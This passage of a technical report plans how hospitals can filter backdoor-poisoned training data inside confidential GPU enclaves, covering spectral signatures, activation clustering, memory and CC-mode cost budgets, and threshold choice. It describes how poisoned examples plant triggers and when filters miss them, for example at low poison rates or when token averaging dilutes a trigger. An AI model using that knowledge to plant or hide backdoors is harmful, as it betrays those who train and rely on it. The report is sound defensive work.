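The last column is less relevant to pooled data, because a hospital that only contributes examples cannot alter the model's weights. For the two triggers that poisoned data alone can plant, layers 8 to 10 were safer than the last layer. Chen, Yang and colleagues combined all twelve layers by putting their distances on a common scale and taking the largest. On these reviews, the combined score missed 0.5% of the poisoned inputs on average and wrongly rejected 6% of the clean ones. The score needs a clean set to set the scale, and these reviews too were test inputs.

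A reasonable plan for a blind run is to save activations from three or four layers in the second half of the network and choose among those layers in a rehearsal on public data. If the hospitals have a clean set, they could instead agree on Jebreel's rule and let the enclave pick the layer. Deleting every example that any layer flags would also delete every layer's false alarms.

### One vector per example

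The program should record activations in a separate pass after training ends, with random cropping and other data augmentation turned off. The weights change with every training batch, so activations recorded from different batches during training are not comparable.

For a classifier, the program should group these vectors by the label the hospital supplied, not by the model's prediction. A text generator's training examples have no class labels, so it is natural to group them by contributor or by kind of task, such as summaries or discharge letters. Very small groups cause trouble in either case. For example, a group of 1,300 examples with 2,048 activations each varies in at most 1,299 directions, so the filter must reduce the dimensions before whitening it.

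Most layers produce more than one vector per example. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last block produces 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions in the picture, and practitioners usually average over the positions. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of one), and the program has to pool these into one vector per document.

A model's activations for a text or program can be turned into vectors in several ways. Chen, Yang and their co-authors used BERT's vector for a special marker at the start of the text. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), which applied spectral signatures to programs, used the encoder's final state in one model and the average of its partial encodings in another. It also tested several vectors per program, one for each output token.

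Averaging the token vectors is the simplest method, but it dilutes a short trigger. If the trigger changes the vectors of five tokens in a 1,000-token document, the average moves by only 0.5% as much as those vectors do. Using the last token's vector avoids this dilution if the model has carried the trigger's effect forward. The first token's vector is no use in models that read only from left to right, as most text generators do, because it can't reflect a trigger that comes later.

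For fine-tuning data, a sensible choice is to save two activation vectors per example, one from the last token of the prompt and one averaged over the answer. The first could reflect a trigger in the prompt, and the second an unusual answer. Saving both takes twice the storage of saving one, and each needs its own threshold.

### How much memory the activations take

The memory needed is the number of examples times the numbers per example times the bytes per number. All the figures below are calculated.

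| What the program stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| 1.28 million images, 2,048 numbers each, 32-bit | 10.5 GB |
| One class of 1,300 of those images | 11 MB |
| The same 1.28 million images without averaging over 49 positions | 514 GB |
| One million documents, one vector of 4,096 numbers each, 16-bit | 8.2 GB |
| The same documents at 1,000 tokens each, with every token kept | 8.2 TB |
| One covariance matrix for 4,096 activations, 32-bit | 67 MB |
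| 1,000 covariance matrices for 2,048 activations, one per class | 16.8 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory on NVIDIA's newer B200, of which CC mode reserves a fixed 700 MB. If CC mode reserves about as much on an H100, roughly 79 GB remains. A rehearsal on the rented machine can confirm this figure.

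Pooled activations therefore fit on either card, but activations for every token would take 8.2 TB, enough to fill about 45 B200s. Saving pooled activations from four layers instead of one takes 33 GB for the million documents, which still fits. Saving them from all the layers of a 32-layer model would take 262 GB.

Storing activations in 16-bit form loses little, because the rounding errors are tiny compared with the spread between examples. The standard 16-bit format rounds each number by at most 0.05%, and the coarser one that many language models use rounds by at most 0.4%.

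### Filtering without storing everything

If memory is tight, the simplest step is to process one class at a time. The program runs a class through the preliminary model, scores it, saves the scores and discards the activations. Neither filter compares examples across classes, so this doesn't change the result. For 1.28 million images in 1,000 equal classes, it cuts the working data from 10.5 GB to 11 MB.

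A text dataset treated as one group cannot be divided in this way, but the spectral-signature filter never needs all the vectors at once.

1. Run the examples through the model in batches. Keep a running sum of the vectors, and a running sum of each vector multiplied by its own transpose.
2. Divide both sums by the number of examples. Subtract the average vector times its transpose from the second, which gives the covariance matrix.
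3. Find the top direction by power iteration: start from a random vector, multiply it by the matrix, rescale it to length 1, and repeat.
4. Run the examples through the model again, and keep only each one's score.

For 4,096 activations per example, this method takes 67 MB for the matrix and 4 MB for a million scores, plus the memory the model needs to process a batch. It also adds the second pass in step 4, unless the program has room to save the activations from the first. The method saves no memory when a class has fewer examples than there are activations per example, as with 1,300 images and 2,048 activations, because the saved activations would take less memory than the matrix.

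The running sums are exact apart from rounding, which can matter because step 2 subtracts one large number from another. In the "bird" class of Tran and colleagues, the average vector had a length of 78.8, and its square is about 22 times the largest variance among the clean birds. The program should add in 32-bit even when the vectors are 16-bit, because 16-bit sums are not precise enough for this subtraction, particularly over a million documents, while 32-bit sums are.

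Power iteration approximates the top singular direction, and its accuracy after a given number of rounds depends on how far the largest singular value exceeds the second. When Tran's group added poisoned plane images to the bird class, the two largest singular values were 1,613 and 1,207. These values imply that each round multiplies the error by 0.56, so 20 rounds reduce it about a hundred-thousandfold. For clean bird images the values were 1,194 and 1,116, and the same accuracy takes about 85 rounds. Slow progress does no harm in a clean class, which has no poison to find. But rare poison also leaves the top two singular values close together, so a program that stops after a small, fixed number of rounds will lose accuracy where accuracy matters most.

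SPECTRE, the version that whitens first, needs up to 100 directions instead of one. The program can find them together by applying the same procedure to 100 vectors while keeping them at right angles. Saving each document's position along all 100 directions takes 400 MB for a million documents, and the program can then compute the robust estimate from those positions.

Activation clustering can share steps 1 and 2. The filter normally applies independent component analysis, but only the whitening affects k-means, and the program can calculate that from the covariance matrix. It finds the ten directions of greatest variance, makes a second pass to record each example's position along them, and divides each position by the standard deviation in that direction. A million documents then take 40 MB, and ordinary k-means can run on all of them.

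If the program has to cluster the full vectors, it can use mini-batches instead. It draws a batch at random, assigns each example to the nearer centre, moves the centres slightly, and repeats with a new batch. This loses accuracy when poison is rare. If 0.25% of the documents are poisoned, a batch of 1,000 contains two or three on average, and about one batch in twelve contains none. The clusters may then reflect an ordinary difference between topics, and a different random seed may give a different split. A batch of 20,000 would contain about 50 poisoned documents and take only 164 MB, so there is little reason to use small batches.

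The silhouette score is the part of activation clustering most likely to exhaust memory. It uses the distance between every pair of examples, and storing these distances takes 100 MB for a class of 5,000 but 4 TB for a million documents. The program can avoid this and still get the exact score by calculating the distances in blocks and keeping two running averages per example, one for each cluster. Estimating the score from a random sample of 10,000 would be faster, but at the same 0.25% poisoning rate, the sample would contain only about 25 poisoned documents.

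### Moving activations to the confidential VM

A program that runs out of GPU memory can move data to the confidential VM, whose memory may be much larger. In CC mode, the data pass through the encrypted bounce buffer in both directions. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an automatic version, in which NVIDIA's driver moves pages of memory back and forth as the program needs them and encrypts each page it moves.

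Moving activations from the GPU to the VM's memory is practical if they are transferred only once. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of about 10 GB per second on a B200. At that rate, 8.2 GB of pooled vectors would take less than a second, while 8.2 TB would take about 14 minutes and require a VM with that much memory.

It works badly for data that the GPU needs repeatedly. Confidential VMs on that system also lack pinned buffers, the reserved memory that normally speeds up these transfers. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping frequently used data on the GPU. Automatic paging is a particular hazard because a program that needs more memory than the GPU has keeps running, but much more slowly. Planners should switch paging off during the rehearsal so that the program stops with an error instead.

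Moving the data one class at a time could also reveal to the host how many scans have each diagnosis, because the size of a class's transfer depends on that number. Gu's group thought that a host might infer the size of certain transfers from their timing. Sending fixed-size blocks, padded where necessary, would hide the boundaries between classes.

### Training memory sets the limit

Training the preliminary model takes far more memory than running the filter afterwards. The program can release the training memory before the filter starts, so the enclave doesn't need room for both at once.

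Training an image network uses most of its memory to store every layer's outputs, which the program needs to calculate the updates. In 32-bit form, ResNet-50's outputs take roughly 90 MB per image, so a batch of 256 takes about 23 GB, which fits easily on an H100. Filtering one class takes 11 MB. Larger or three-dimensional scans need more memory for training, but the program can use smaller batches.

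For a language model, the main memory problem is storing the weights and the values used to update them. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages used to compute the updates. Layer outputs need additional memory.

| Preliminary model | Training memory before layer outputs (calculated) | One H100 | One B200 |
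|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | Too large | Fits |
| 13 billion parameters | 208 GB | Too large | Too large |

Moving part of the training state to the VM's memory would be slow, because the program uses it at every step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, moving the full-precision weights and running averages in and out of the GPU would take about 17 seconds per step at the B200's measured transfer speed. Spreading the model over several H100s avoids these transfers, but Hopper leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted.

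Engineers usually fit a large language model on one card by freezing its weights and training small added matrices called low-rank adapters. The frozen weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 GB, so an H100 has ample room. If the hospitals will train the final model this way, the preliminary model should match it, and the filter should read layers after the first adapters. If they will train all the final model's weights, adapters may learn a backdoor less strongly than the final training will, so the hospitals would do better to rent a larger card.

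Planners should choose a GPU that suits the preliminary model's training run. The filter's own statistics become the memory limit only if the program stores activations for every token or image position, or stores every pairwise distance, and it can avoid all three.

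## Running time and cost on H100 and Blackwell GPUs

The preliminary training run accounts for nearly all the time that either filter adds. Collecting and scoring the activations afterward takes minutes, even for a dataset the size of ImageNet. CC mode also lengthens every training run, by roughly 7% to 50% in most published tests on real hardware. The budgets below combine those test results with assumed training speeds.

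### Where CC mode costs time

CC mode barely affects arithmetic inside the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that large matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell card, ran at 99.8% of normal speed in CC mode. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) found that the computation itself took 0.48% longer on average across a wide set of GPU programs on an H100. The delays come from copying data between the confidential VM and the GPU, sending commands to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs.

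Copies are slow because the CPU has to encrypt them in software, and NVIDIA's driver uses only about one CPU core per GPU for this. The table gives the published speeds for large copies to the GPU. A dash means the test has no stated figure. Pageable memory is ordinary memory, as opposed to reserved pinned buffers.

| Measured by | GPU | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | – | 3.0 GB/s |
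| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pageable memory | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, single-GPU copy tests | B200 | – | about 10 GB/s |
| Asad and Grunseid, no test named | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, give two speeds for the same machine. They measured 10 GB/s in tests on one GPU, varying the copy size and the number of CPU threads. They give 3.5 GB/s in their discussion of links between GPUs, but don't describe the test behind it. The 10 GB/s figure is better for planning on Blackwell because the other two teams measured similar speeds.

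The H100's copy speed of 3.0 GB/s probably reflects a slow CPU rather than the GPU. One core of that machine could encrypt only 3.4 GB/s, and the H200, also a Hopper GPU, reached 10 GB/s with a different host. Anyone renting a confidential GPU should therefore test its copy speed before relying on a budget.

Adding CPU threads does not help; with 16 threads, the speed on the B200 fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang increased the speed by running several separate processes, reaching 34 GB/s on the B300. They also found that a copy meant to run in the background makes the program wait until it finishes, so a training program now loses time when it loads the next batch while the GPU works on the current one.

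Small copies are especially inefficient because each copy adds a fixed delay, so a program should send data in a few large blocks. On the B200, 4 KB copies moved only 0.13 GB/s. Estimates of this delay range from 3–6 µs in the B200 tests to about 330 µs in Yin and Wang's.

The second delay affects the commands the CPU sends to launch kernels, the many small routines that a training program runs on the GPU. On a single B200, CC mode raised the launch time from 3.45 to 15.7 µs, an increase of about 12 µs. Asad and Grunseid call this increase a floor, and their other results support that. A launch took about 31 µs when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential VM, and a simulated workload with 181 launches per step slowed by 3.7 ms per step, or about 20 µs per launch. On B300s, Verma and Drean measured an increase from 7.4 to 26 µs.

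These overheads don't always lengthen the run, because the CPU can queue launches in advance. If each kernel runs long enough, the next launch is ready by the time it finishes. Yang and colleagues saw this in programs with long kernels, but programs with many short kernels slowed down.

A CUDA graph avoids most of the launch overhead. The program records a fixed sequence of launches once and then replays it with a single command. In the simulated workload, CC mode made each step 2.4 times as long with separate launches but only 4% longer with a graph.

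### Training on one H100

Yang and colleagues trained six image networks, including ResNet50 and VGG16, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. With batches of 64 images, CC mode lengthened training by 31% on average and by 53% in the worst case. With batches of 1,024, the average increase was 6.7%. A larger batch gives the GPU more work per launch and per copy, so the fixed overhead of each takes up a smaller share of training time.

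Lower precision sped up training only with large batches. Automatic mixed precision, which does some of the arithmetic in 16-bit form, adds conversion steps. At a batch size of 64, training with it in CC mode took 51% longer on average than 32-bit training with CC mode off. At 1,024, it took 8% less time than that baseline, and full 16-bit training took 28% less. Changing the batch size and number format can therefore sometimes offset the entire slowdown from CC mode, although the same changes would also speed up a run outside the enclave.

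The researchers ran the GPU in a developer setting that allows performance measurements. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this setting keeps all the encryption on, so the slowdowns should be close to those of normal CC mode.

An older NVIDIA test, from 2023, showed a much larger slowdown, with CC mode cutting the training speed of a ResNet by about 40% (cited in Jog, 2025, *Analyzing and Addressing Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*). The slowdown depends heavily on how many bytes a model reads for each unit of computation. Training a recommendation model that reads a lot of data but does little arithmetic with it took 3.4 times as long on an H100 with CC mode on.

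CC mode also slows programs that repeatedly move the same data in and out of GPU memory. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, served several language models from one H100 that could hold only one at a time. With CC mode off, it handled 45% to 70% more requests, mainly because it could load models faster. They tested inference, not training, but a filter that repeatedly swaps its preliminary model or activations out of GPU memory would slow down for the same reason. Automatic paging is even slower. In Yang and colleagues' tests, kernels that relied on it ran 189 times slower on average in CC mode than ordinary kernels did with CC mode off.

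### Training on eight GPUs

Hospitals that need more than one H100 have little choice of configuration. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two modes for Hopper GPUs. The first gives a confidential VM a single GPU. The second, Protected PCIe, gives one VM all eight GPUs in a particular type of server. In this mode, the driver still encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs, but data travel between the GPUs over NVLink unencrypted. Someone able to tap those links could read the layer outputs and model updates that the GPUs exchange during training, which can contain information about the scans.

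Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic too, and a VM can have fewer than eight GPUs. Yin and Wang list groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs on the B300.

Two teams have measured training on eight real GPUs in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid trained two language models on B200s. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs AI models in enclaves, fine-tuned existing models on H200s and B300s. The table converts the reported loss of speed into extra time, so a 21% loss of speed becomes a 27% increase in time.

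| Training job | GPUs | Extra time in CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, bf16 | 8 B200s | 13% |
| The same model, FP8 | 8 B200s | 24% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200s | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, low-rank adapters | 8 B300s | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, low-rank adapters | 8 H200s | 48% |

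The number formats bf16 and FP8 use 16 and 8 bits. FP8 should make arithmetic faster, but the 41-billion-parameter model trained slightly slower with FP8 than with bf16 even with CC mode off, by 0.55 seconds per step. In CC mode the difference grew to 2.2 seconds. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs.

The paper attributes the whole increase on the B200s to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Encryption slowed direct transfers over NVLink by 11% to 18%. The paper reports a speed loss of about 10% for the operations that add up results across GPUs during training, but the speeds it lists imply a loss of 13% to 16%.

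Encryption cannot fully explain the slowdown, because the H200s slowed down about as much as the B300s without encrypting NVLink. Verma and Drean found that in CC mode each small exchange between GPUs took 9–13 µs longer on the H200s and 10–15 µs longer on the B300s. They think NVIDIA's firmware, which they could not inspect, adds this fixed delay. In CC mode, Blackwell GPUs also can't use the switch between them to do some of the addition, so they have to do it themselves.

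Low-rank adapters have a higher overhead because they reduce the arithmetic in each step but keep most of the launches and exchanges. The teams also used different training software and models, which may explain some of the gap between 13% on the B200s and 27% on the B300s. Verma and Drean ran each training test once per mode. A budget for fine-tuning on eight GPUs should allow 20% to 50% extra until a trial run gives a better figure.

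### The 8.68-fold slowdown on four GPUs

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger slowdown. On four GPUs, each training step took an average of 8.68 times as long with protection as without it. The ratio was 3.29 for ResNet-50 and about 42 for the largest version of GPT-2, an older language model. If these figures held for real enclaves, a second training run on several GPUs could be unaffordable.

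NVIDIA had not released suitable drivers for several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own GPU routines to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the data and added them to ordinary training. These results are therefore not measurements of CC mode.

In the training setup studied, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then average their updates by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, the emulation needed 4(n − 1) encryptions or decryptions per exchange on each GPU, or 12 with four GPUs. The largest GPT-2 needed 142 exchanges per training step, so each of the four GPUs ran 1,704 encryptions or decryptions per step, which took computing time away from training.

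Lee and colleagues compared their emulation with one real H100 in CC mode. Training times differed by at most 16% for the image networks and by 1.3% on average for the language models. Because the test used only one GPU, it could not check the emulated data exchange between GPUs, which was the part that caused the slowdown.

The later hardware measurements allow a rough check. Without protection, exchanges between GPUs took at most 2.6% of a training step for the largest GPT-2. If encryption cuts the link's speed by 18%, that share would rise to about 3.2% of the original step. Adding 15 µs to each of the 142 exchanges would add about 2 ms, or about 1% of a 200 ms step, the shortest in the unprotected two-GPU tests. Together, these encryption delays would lengthen the step by less than 2%, rather than 42-fold.

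The two results therefore describe different systems. The 8.68-fold slowdown comes from encrypting GPU traffic with software that competes with training for the same processors. Planners should use the 11% to 48% that the other two teams measured on real hardware. In the emulation, combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones cut the slowdown for GPT-2 from about 42-fold to threefold. The same technique applies to real hardware, but the gain should be much smaller because there is far less delay to remove.

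### How many training runs each filter needs

Without a filter, the hospitals train one model. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both require training a preliminary model and then a final model on the data left after filtering. Exclusionary reclassification, the most accurate of the three verdict rules, also requires training at least one model without the suspicious clusters.

| Plan | Training runs in total |
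|---|---|
| No filter | 1 |
| Spectral signatures | 2 |
| Activation clustering with the size or silhouette rule | 2 |
| Both filters on the same preliminary model | 2 |
| Activation clustering, reclassifying all suspicious clusters together | 3 |
| Activation clustering, reclassifying each of C classes separately | 2 + C |

Some plans can skip a training run. If activation clustering flags nothing, the preliminary model can serve as the final one, provided that the hospitals trained it to the same standard. The spectral-signature filter always deletes examples, so it never allows this. If reclassification shows that every removed cluster was poison, the model trained for that check can also serve as the final one, because it has already learned from exactly the data the hospitals want to keep.

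Reclassifying all the clusters together takes much less GPU time than taking one class at a time, but it removes about 40% of a clean dataset, and a model trained on the rest may classify the removed examples less reliably. Applying the size or silhouette rule first would leave fewer clusters to remove, but could miss poison in a cluster that passes.

Sharpness-aware training roughly doubles the computation in the preliminary run, so it counts as one extra run. A full rehearsal on public data takes as much computation as the real job, but the hospitals can do most of it on cheaper GPUs without CC mode and use the enclave only to check the timings.

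### A budget for an ImageNet-size job

The first budget is for training ResNet-50 on 1.28 million images with one GPU. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each image measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with one byte per value, which comes to 150,528 bytes.
- Training takes 90 epochs in batches of 256, so there are 5,000 steps per epoch and 450,000 in total.
- With CC mode off, the GPU trains on 2,500 images per second. Each step needs 1,000 kernel launches. Both are round planning figures, not measurements.
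- CC mode copies data at 10 GB/s and adds 12 µs per launch, as on the B200.
- Copies and launch charges never overlap with computation, which makes this a cautious estimate.
- The GPU costs $5 an hour. This is also a round figure and not a quoted price, so planners should replace it with their provider's current rate for a confidential GPU. The costs scale in proportion.

One epoch moves 193 GB of images, which takes 19 seconds at 10 GB/s. Its five million kernel launches add 60 seconds, and the computation takes 512 seconds.

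| Part of one training run | Time (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Computation | 12.8 hours |
| Copying images | 0.5 hours |
| Launch charges | 1.5 hours |
| Total in CC mode | 14.8 hours |

CC mode would thus add about 15% to the running time. In practice, much of the launch time should overlap with computation. At 15.7 µs each, 1,000 launches take 16 ms, while the computation in a step takes 102 ms, so the CPU can easily queue kernels faster than the GPU runs them. If it does, the run takes 13.3 hours and CC mode adds 4%.

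The copy speed and the image format matter more. At the 3 GB/s measured on an H100, copying takes 1.6 hours instead of 0.5. If the program also converts the images to 32-bit numbers before sending them, copying takes 6.4 hours, half as long as the computation. Slow copying and 32-bit images together could explain much of the 40% loss of speed in NVIDIA's 2023 test. Sending 8-bit images and converting them on the GPU avoids the fourfold increase in copying time.

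Keeping the whole dataset on the GPU would avoid repeated copies, but the dataset is 193 GB, slightly more than the 183 GB available on a B200 and far more than an H100 has. A CUDA graph would still remove nearly all of the launch overhead.

After training, the program runs every image through the preliminary model once more to collect the activations. A training step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as long, so the forward pass alone should handle about 7,500 images per second. Including copies and launch overhead, collecting the activations takes about three and a half minutes.

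The spectral-signature filter then computes the top direction for each of 1,000 classes. With 100 rounds of power iteration per class and four launches per round, this takes about six seconds of launch time and very little arithmetic. Computing the full singular value decomposition of each class's 1,280-by-2,048 matrix instead would take roughly 67 trillion operations in total, or 11 minutes on a CPU doing 100 billion operations per second. This is still under 2% of one training run. Reducing each class to ten components and running k-means should take a few minutes at most.

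SPECTRE may be an exception, since trying every number of directions up to 100 in each of 1,000 classes means running its filter 100,000 times. Hospitals that prefer SPECTRE should time it on a few classes before setting a budget.

The table assumes that the final run takes as long as the preliminary one, although the filter will have deleted some of the data. It also assumes that reclassification removes 40% of the images, which shortens that run to 8.9 hours.

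| Plan | GPU-hours (calculated) | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, CC mode off | 12.8 | $64 |
| No filter, CC mode on | 14.8 | $74 |
| Spectral signatures, or clustering with the size or silhouette rule | 30 | $150 |
| Clustering with one reclassification run | 39 | $190 |
| Clustering with a separate reclassification run for each class | about 14,800 | about $74,000 |

Filtering doubles the cost, and CC mode adds a few dollars per run. Running reclassification separately for every class would occupy one GPU for 20 months, so it is impractical for datasets with many classes. If reclassification removes only a few clusters, its training run takes nearly the full 14.8 hours and the total rises to about 44 hours.

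### A budget for a CIFAR-size job

A small dataset gives the GPU less work per launch, so CC mode adds proportionally more time. This time estimate is for a ResNet18 trained on 50,000 images of 3,072 bytes each, for 200 epochs in batches of 128, or 78,200 steps. It assumes 25,000 images per second with CC mode off and 400 launches per step, which are again planning figures. The program makes one copy per step, and each copy has the 330 µs fixed overhead that Yin and Wang measured.

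| Part of one training run | Separate launches, new copy each step | CUDA graph, data kept on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 400 s | 400 s |
| Launch charges | 375 s | 1 s |
| Copying images | 29 s | under 1 s |
| Total in CC mode (calculated) | 804 s | about 401 s |

In the left-hand column, CC mode doubles the training time. Overlapping launches with computation helps less here than in the ImageNet job because the computation in a step takes 5.1 ms but launching its 400 kernels takes 6.3 ms, so the GPU has to wait even if the CPU never pauses. With perfect overlap, the run would take about 520 seconds, 30% longer than with CC mode off. That is close to the 31% average that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 with batches of 64, which suggests that the assumptions are reasonable, though the close match is partly luck.

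The CUDA graph accounts for most of the time saved. Keeping the images on the GPU saves less than half a minute, but it is easy to do because the whole dataset takes only 154 MB. The graph won't remove the overhead completely. In Asad and Grunseid's simulated workload, each replay still took about 90 µs longer in CC mode, which would add seven seconds to this run.

A CUDA graph repeats the same operations on batches of the same size. The program therefore has to drop or pad a smaller last batch, and do any random cropping and flipping on the GPU. Sharpness-aware training can also run as a graph, because its two gradient calculations follow the same order in every step. Anti-backdoor learning needs more care if the program uses each example's current loss to decide how to handle that example.

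| Plan | Separate launches | CUDA graph | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 13 min | 7 min | $0.56–1.12 |
| Spectral signatures, or clustering with the size or silhouette rule | 27 min | 13 min | $1.11–2.23 |
| Clustering with one reclassification run | 35 min | 17 min | $1.45–2.90 |
| Clustering with a separate reclassification run for each of ten classes | about 2.6 hours | about 1.3 hours | $6–13 |

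Collecting activations and running either filter adds only seconds. For a job this small, the provider's minimum charge and the machine's start-up time could cost more than the job itself. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up time. Even separate reclassification runs for all ten classes are affordable, so hospitals with small datasets have little reason to choose a less accurate rule to save money.

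### A budget for fine-tuning a language model

Language models cost more because they often need several GPUs for many hours. A fine-tuning job that takes ten hours on eight B300s with CC mode off uses 80 GPU-hours. If CC mode slowed it as much as it slowed Llama 3.3 70B, the job would use 101 GPU-hours when training all the weights, or 114 with low-rank adapters.

A preliminary run doubles these totals to about 203 and 228 GPU-hours. At the same assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the complete job costs between $1,010 and $1,140, compared with $400 for a single run outside an enclave. B300s may cost more than $5 an hour to rent. These totals exclude the forward pass that collects the activations. That pass processes each document once and needs no backward pass, so it should take at most about a third as long as one epoch of training all the weights. This is a noticeable addition if the fine-tuning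 lasts only one epoch.

For such jobs, whether a filter needs a preliminary model matters more than which filter is chosen. GradSentry does not need one, but how long its gradient calculations take in CC mode is unknown.

### Timing a job without a profiler

Planners should replace the assumed speeds with their own measurements, but CC mode limits the tools they can use. Engineers normally find the slow parts of a GPU program with a profiler, which reads performance counters on the card. NVIDIA disables these counters in CC mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

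CUDA events, the standard way to time GPU operations, are also unreliable in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid found that they can return negative durations. Some software uses these timers to choose the fastest version of a kernel, so a wrong timing may lead it to pick a slower one and slow the program down without any error message. Asad and Grunseid instead used the GPU's global clock or measured how much work the machine finished in a given time.

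The developer setting that Yang and colleagues used makes the counters available while leaving encryption on. The hospitals can use it to rehearse with public scans, but they should not send real scans to a GPU in that setting. Detailed tracing also slows the program, so the budget should use timings from a separate rehearsal in normal CC mode.

That rehearsal needs only a few hundred steps, run with CC mode on and again with it off, to show how much time CC mode adds to each step. Multiplying the time per step by the total number of steps gives the length of the run. The first launches of each kernel are unusually slow, so timing should start after a warm-up. The machine should also be restarted before every test. Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% slowdown on a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state.

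## Setting thresholds and testing the filter without seeing the data

A rehearsal on public scans gives the hospitals usable timings, but thresholds that work on public scans may not work on the hospitals' own scans. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that the right threshold depends on the share of poison, the kind of attack and the dataset, and concludes that a user who knows none of these can hardly choose a threshold. Analysts normally look at the data to choose one, but in a blind run they have only what the program can compute.

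| With visible data, an analyst can | In a blind run, the program can |
|---|---|
| Look at flagged examples and restore the genuine ones | Retrain without them and check whether the new model still gives them their labels |
| Try several values of ε and look at the examples near each cut-off | Try several values and compare the counts |
| See whether a small cluster is poison or a rare genuine group | Count how many contributors supplied the cluster |
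| Spot the trigger, add it to test images and measure whether the backdoor still works | Do this only with a trigger it has planted itself |

*Pick your Poison* (2023) assumes that a defender who suspects a backdoor will distrust the model's output for the suspected class. If the enclave releases the name of a suspicious class, radiologists can double-check the finished model's diagnoses for that class without seeing anyone's training scans.

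### The cost of a wrong ε

The spectral-signature filter deletes 1.5ε examples from every class, where ε is a count. The table shows the effect of a wrong ε in the setup of Tran and colleagues, which has 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 500 poisoned ones added to a single class. Its figures are based on the assumption that the poisoned images have the highest scores in their class.

| Limit given to the filter | Deleted per class | Poisoned images removed | Clean images deleted (calculated) |
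|---|---|---|---|
| 250, half the true number | 375 | 375 of 500 | 3,375 (6.8%) |
| 334, two-thirds | 501 | 500 of 500 | 4,510 (9.0%) |
| 500, correct | 750 | 500 of 500 | 7,000 (14%) |
| 1,000, twice the true number | 1,500 | 500 of 500 | 14,500 (29%) |
| 500, but there is no poison | 750 | – | 7,500 (15%) |

The factor of 1.5 covers an underestimate of up to a third. If the estimate is any lower, some poison stays in the data however well the filter ranks the images. Halving the limit leaves at least 125 poisoned images, and in the SPECTRE experiments 125 images with a one-pixel trigger were enough to create a backdoor that worked 62.7% of the time. Doubling the limit removes no more poison and roughly doubles the loss of clean data.

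Losing clean data is often the less harmful mistake. When Qi and colleagues tested the spectral filter on data without poison, removing 15% of CIFAR-10 lowered test accuracy from 94.1% to 91.3%, and removing 39% of the German traffic signs lowered it from 97.0% to 94.8%. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that deleting 10% of a collection of captioned web images hardly affected performance on clean images, probably because such collections contain a lot of junk, which should be less common in hospital scans.

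Which images the filter deletes can affect accuracy more than how many it deletes. In the same unpoisoned test, activation clustering deleted only 3.5% of CIFAR-10, yet accuracy fell to 91.6%. STRIP, a different type of detector, deleted 10.3% and left accuracy at 92.8%. Since 3.5% of the dataset is 1,750 images, clustering may have removed about a third of one class. If all the lost accuracy came from that class, its accuracy would have dropped by 25 percentage points. The hospitals should therefore have the enclave report accuracy for each diagnosis as well as overall.

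Deleting only from the target class, which SPECTRE tries to identify, would cut the number of clean images lost at the correct limit from 7,000 to 250. Even a rough guess at the target class helps: when Qi and colleagues let SPECTRE delete only from the more suspicious half of the classes, the loss on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 halved to 7.5% of images.

The hospitals can choose ε based on how much data they are willing to lose. If they accept losing at most 5% of any class, the filter can delete 2,500 scans from a class of 50,000, far more than the 100 to 500 poisoned samples that Abtahi and colleagues found sufficient for an attack. In a class of 2,000 scans it can delete only 100, so it could not remove 250 poisoned scans even if it ranked them all first. For small classes, the hospitals have to accept a larger loss or rely on other checks. Removing a fixed number of scans from every class is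 even riskier, because a rare class could lose half its examples even with the cap of half a class that Qi's group used.

Letting the program choose what share of the data to delete solves only part of the problem. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image-text datasets that ranks examples in several ways and sets its own cut-off from how well the rankings agree. On a dataset with 20% poison, deleting a fixed 5% left the attack working 97.6% of the time, while deleting the share the filter chose cut this to 4.0%. But the filter missed the poison when the same attack was tested at four lower poison fractions, all under 5%. It also deleted 5–10% of the examples in datasets that contained no poison.

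### Rare diseases and unusual scanners

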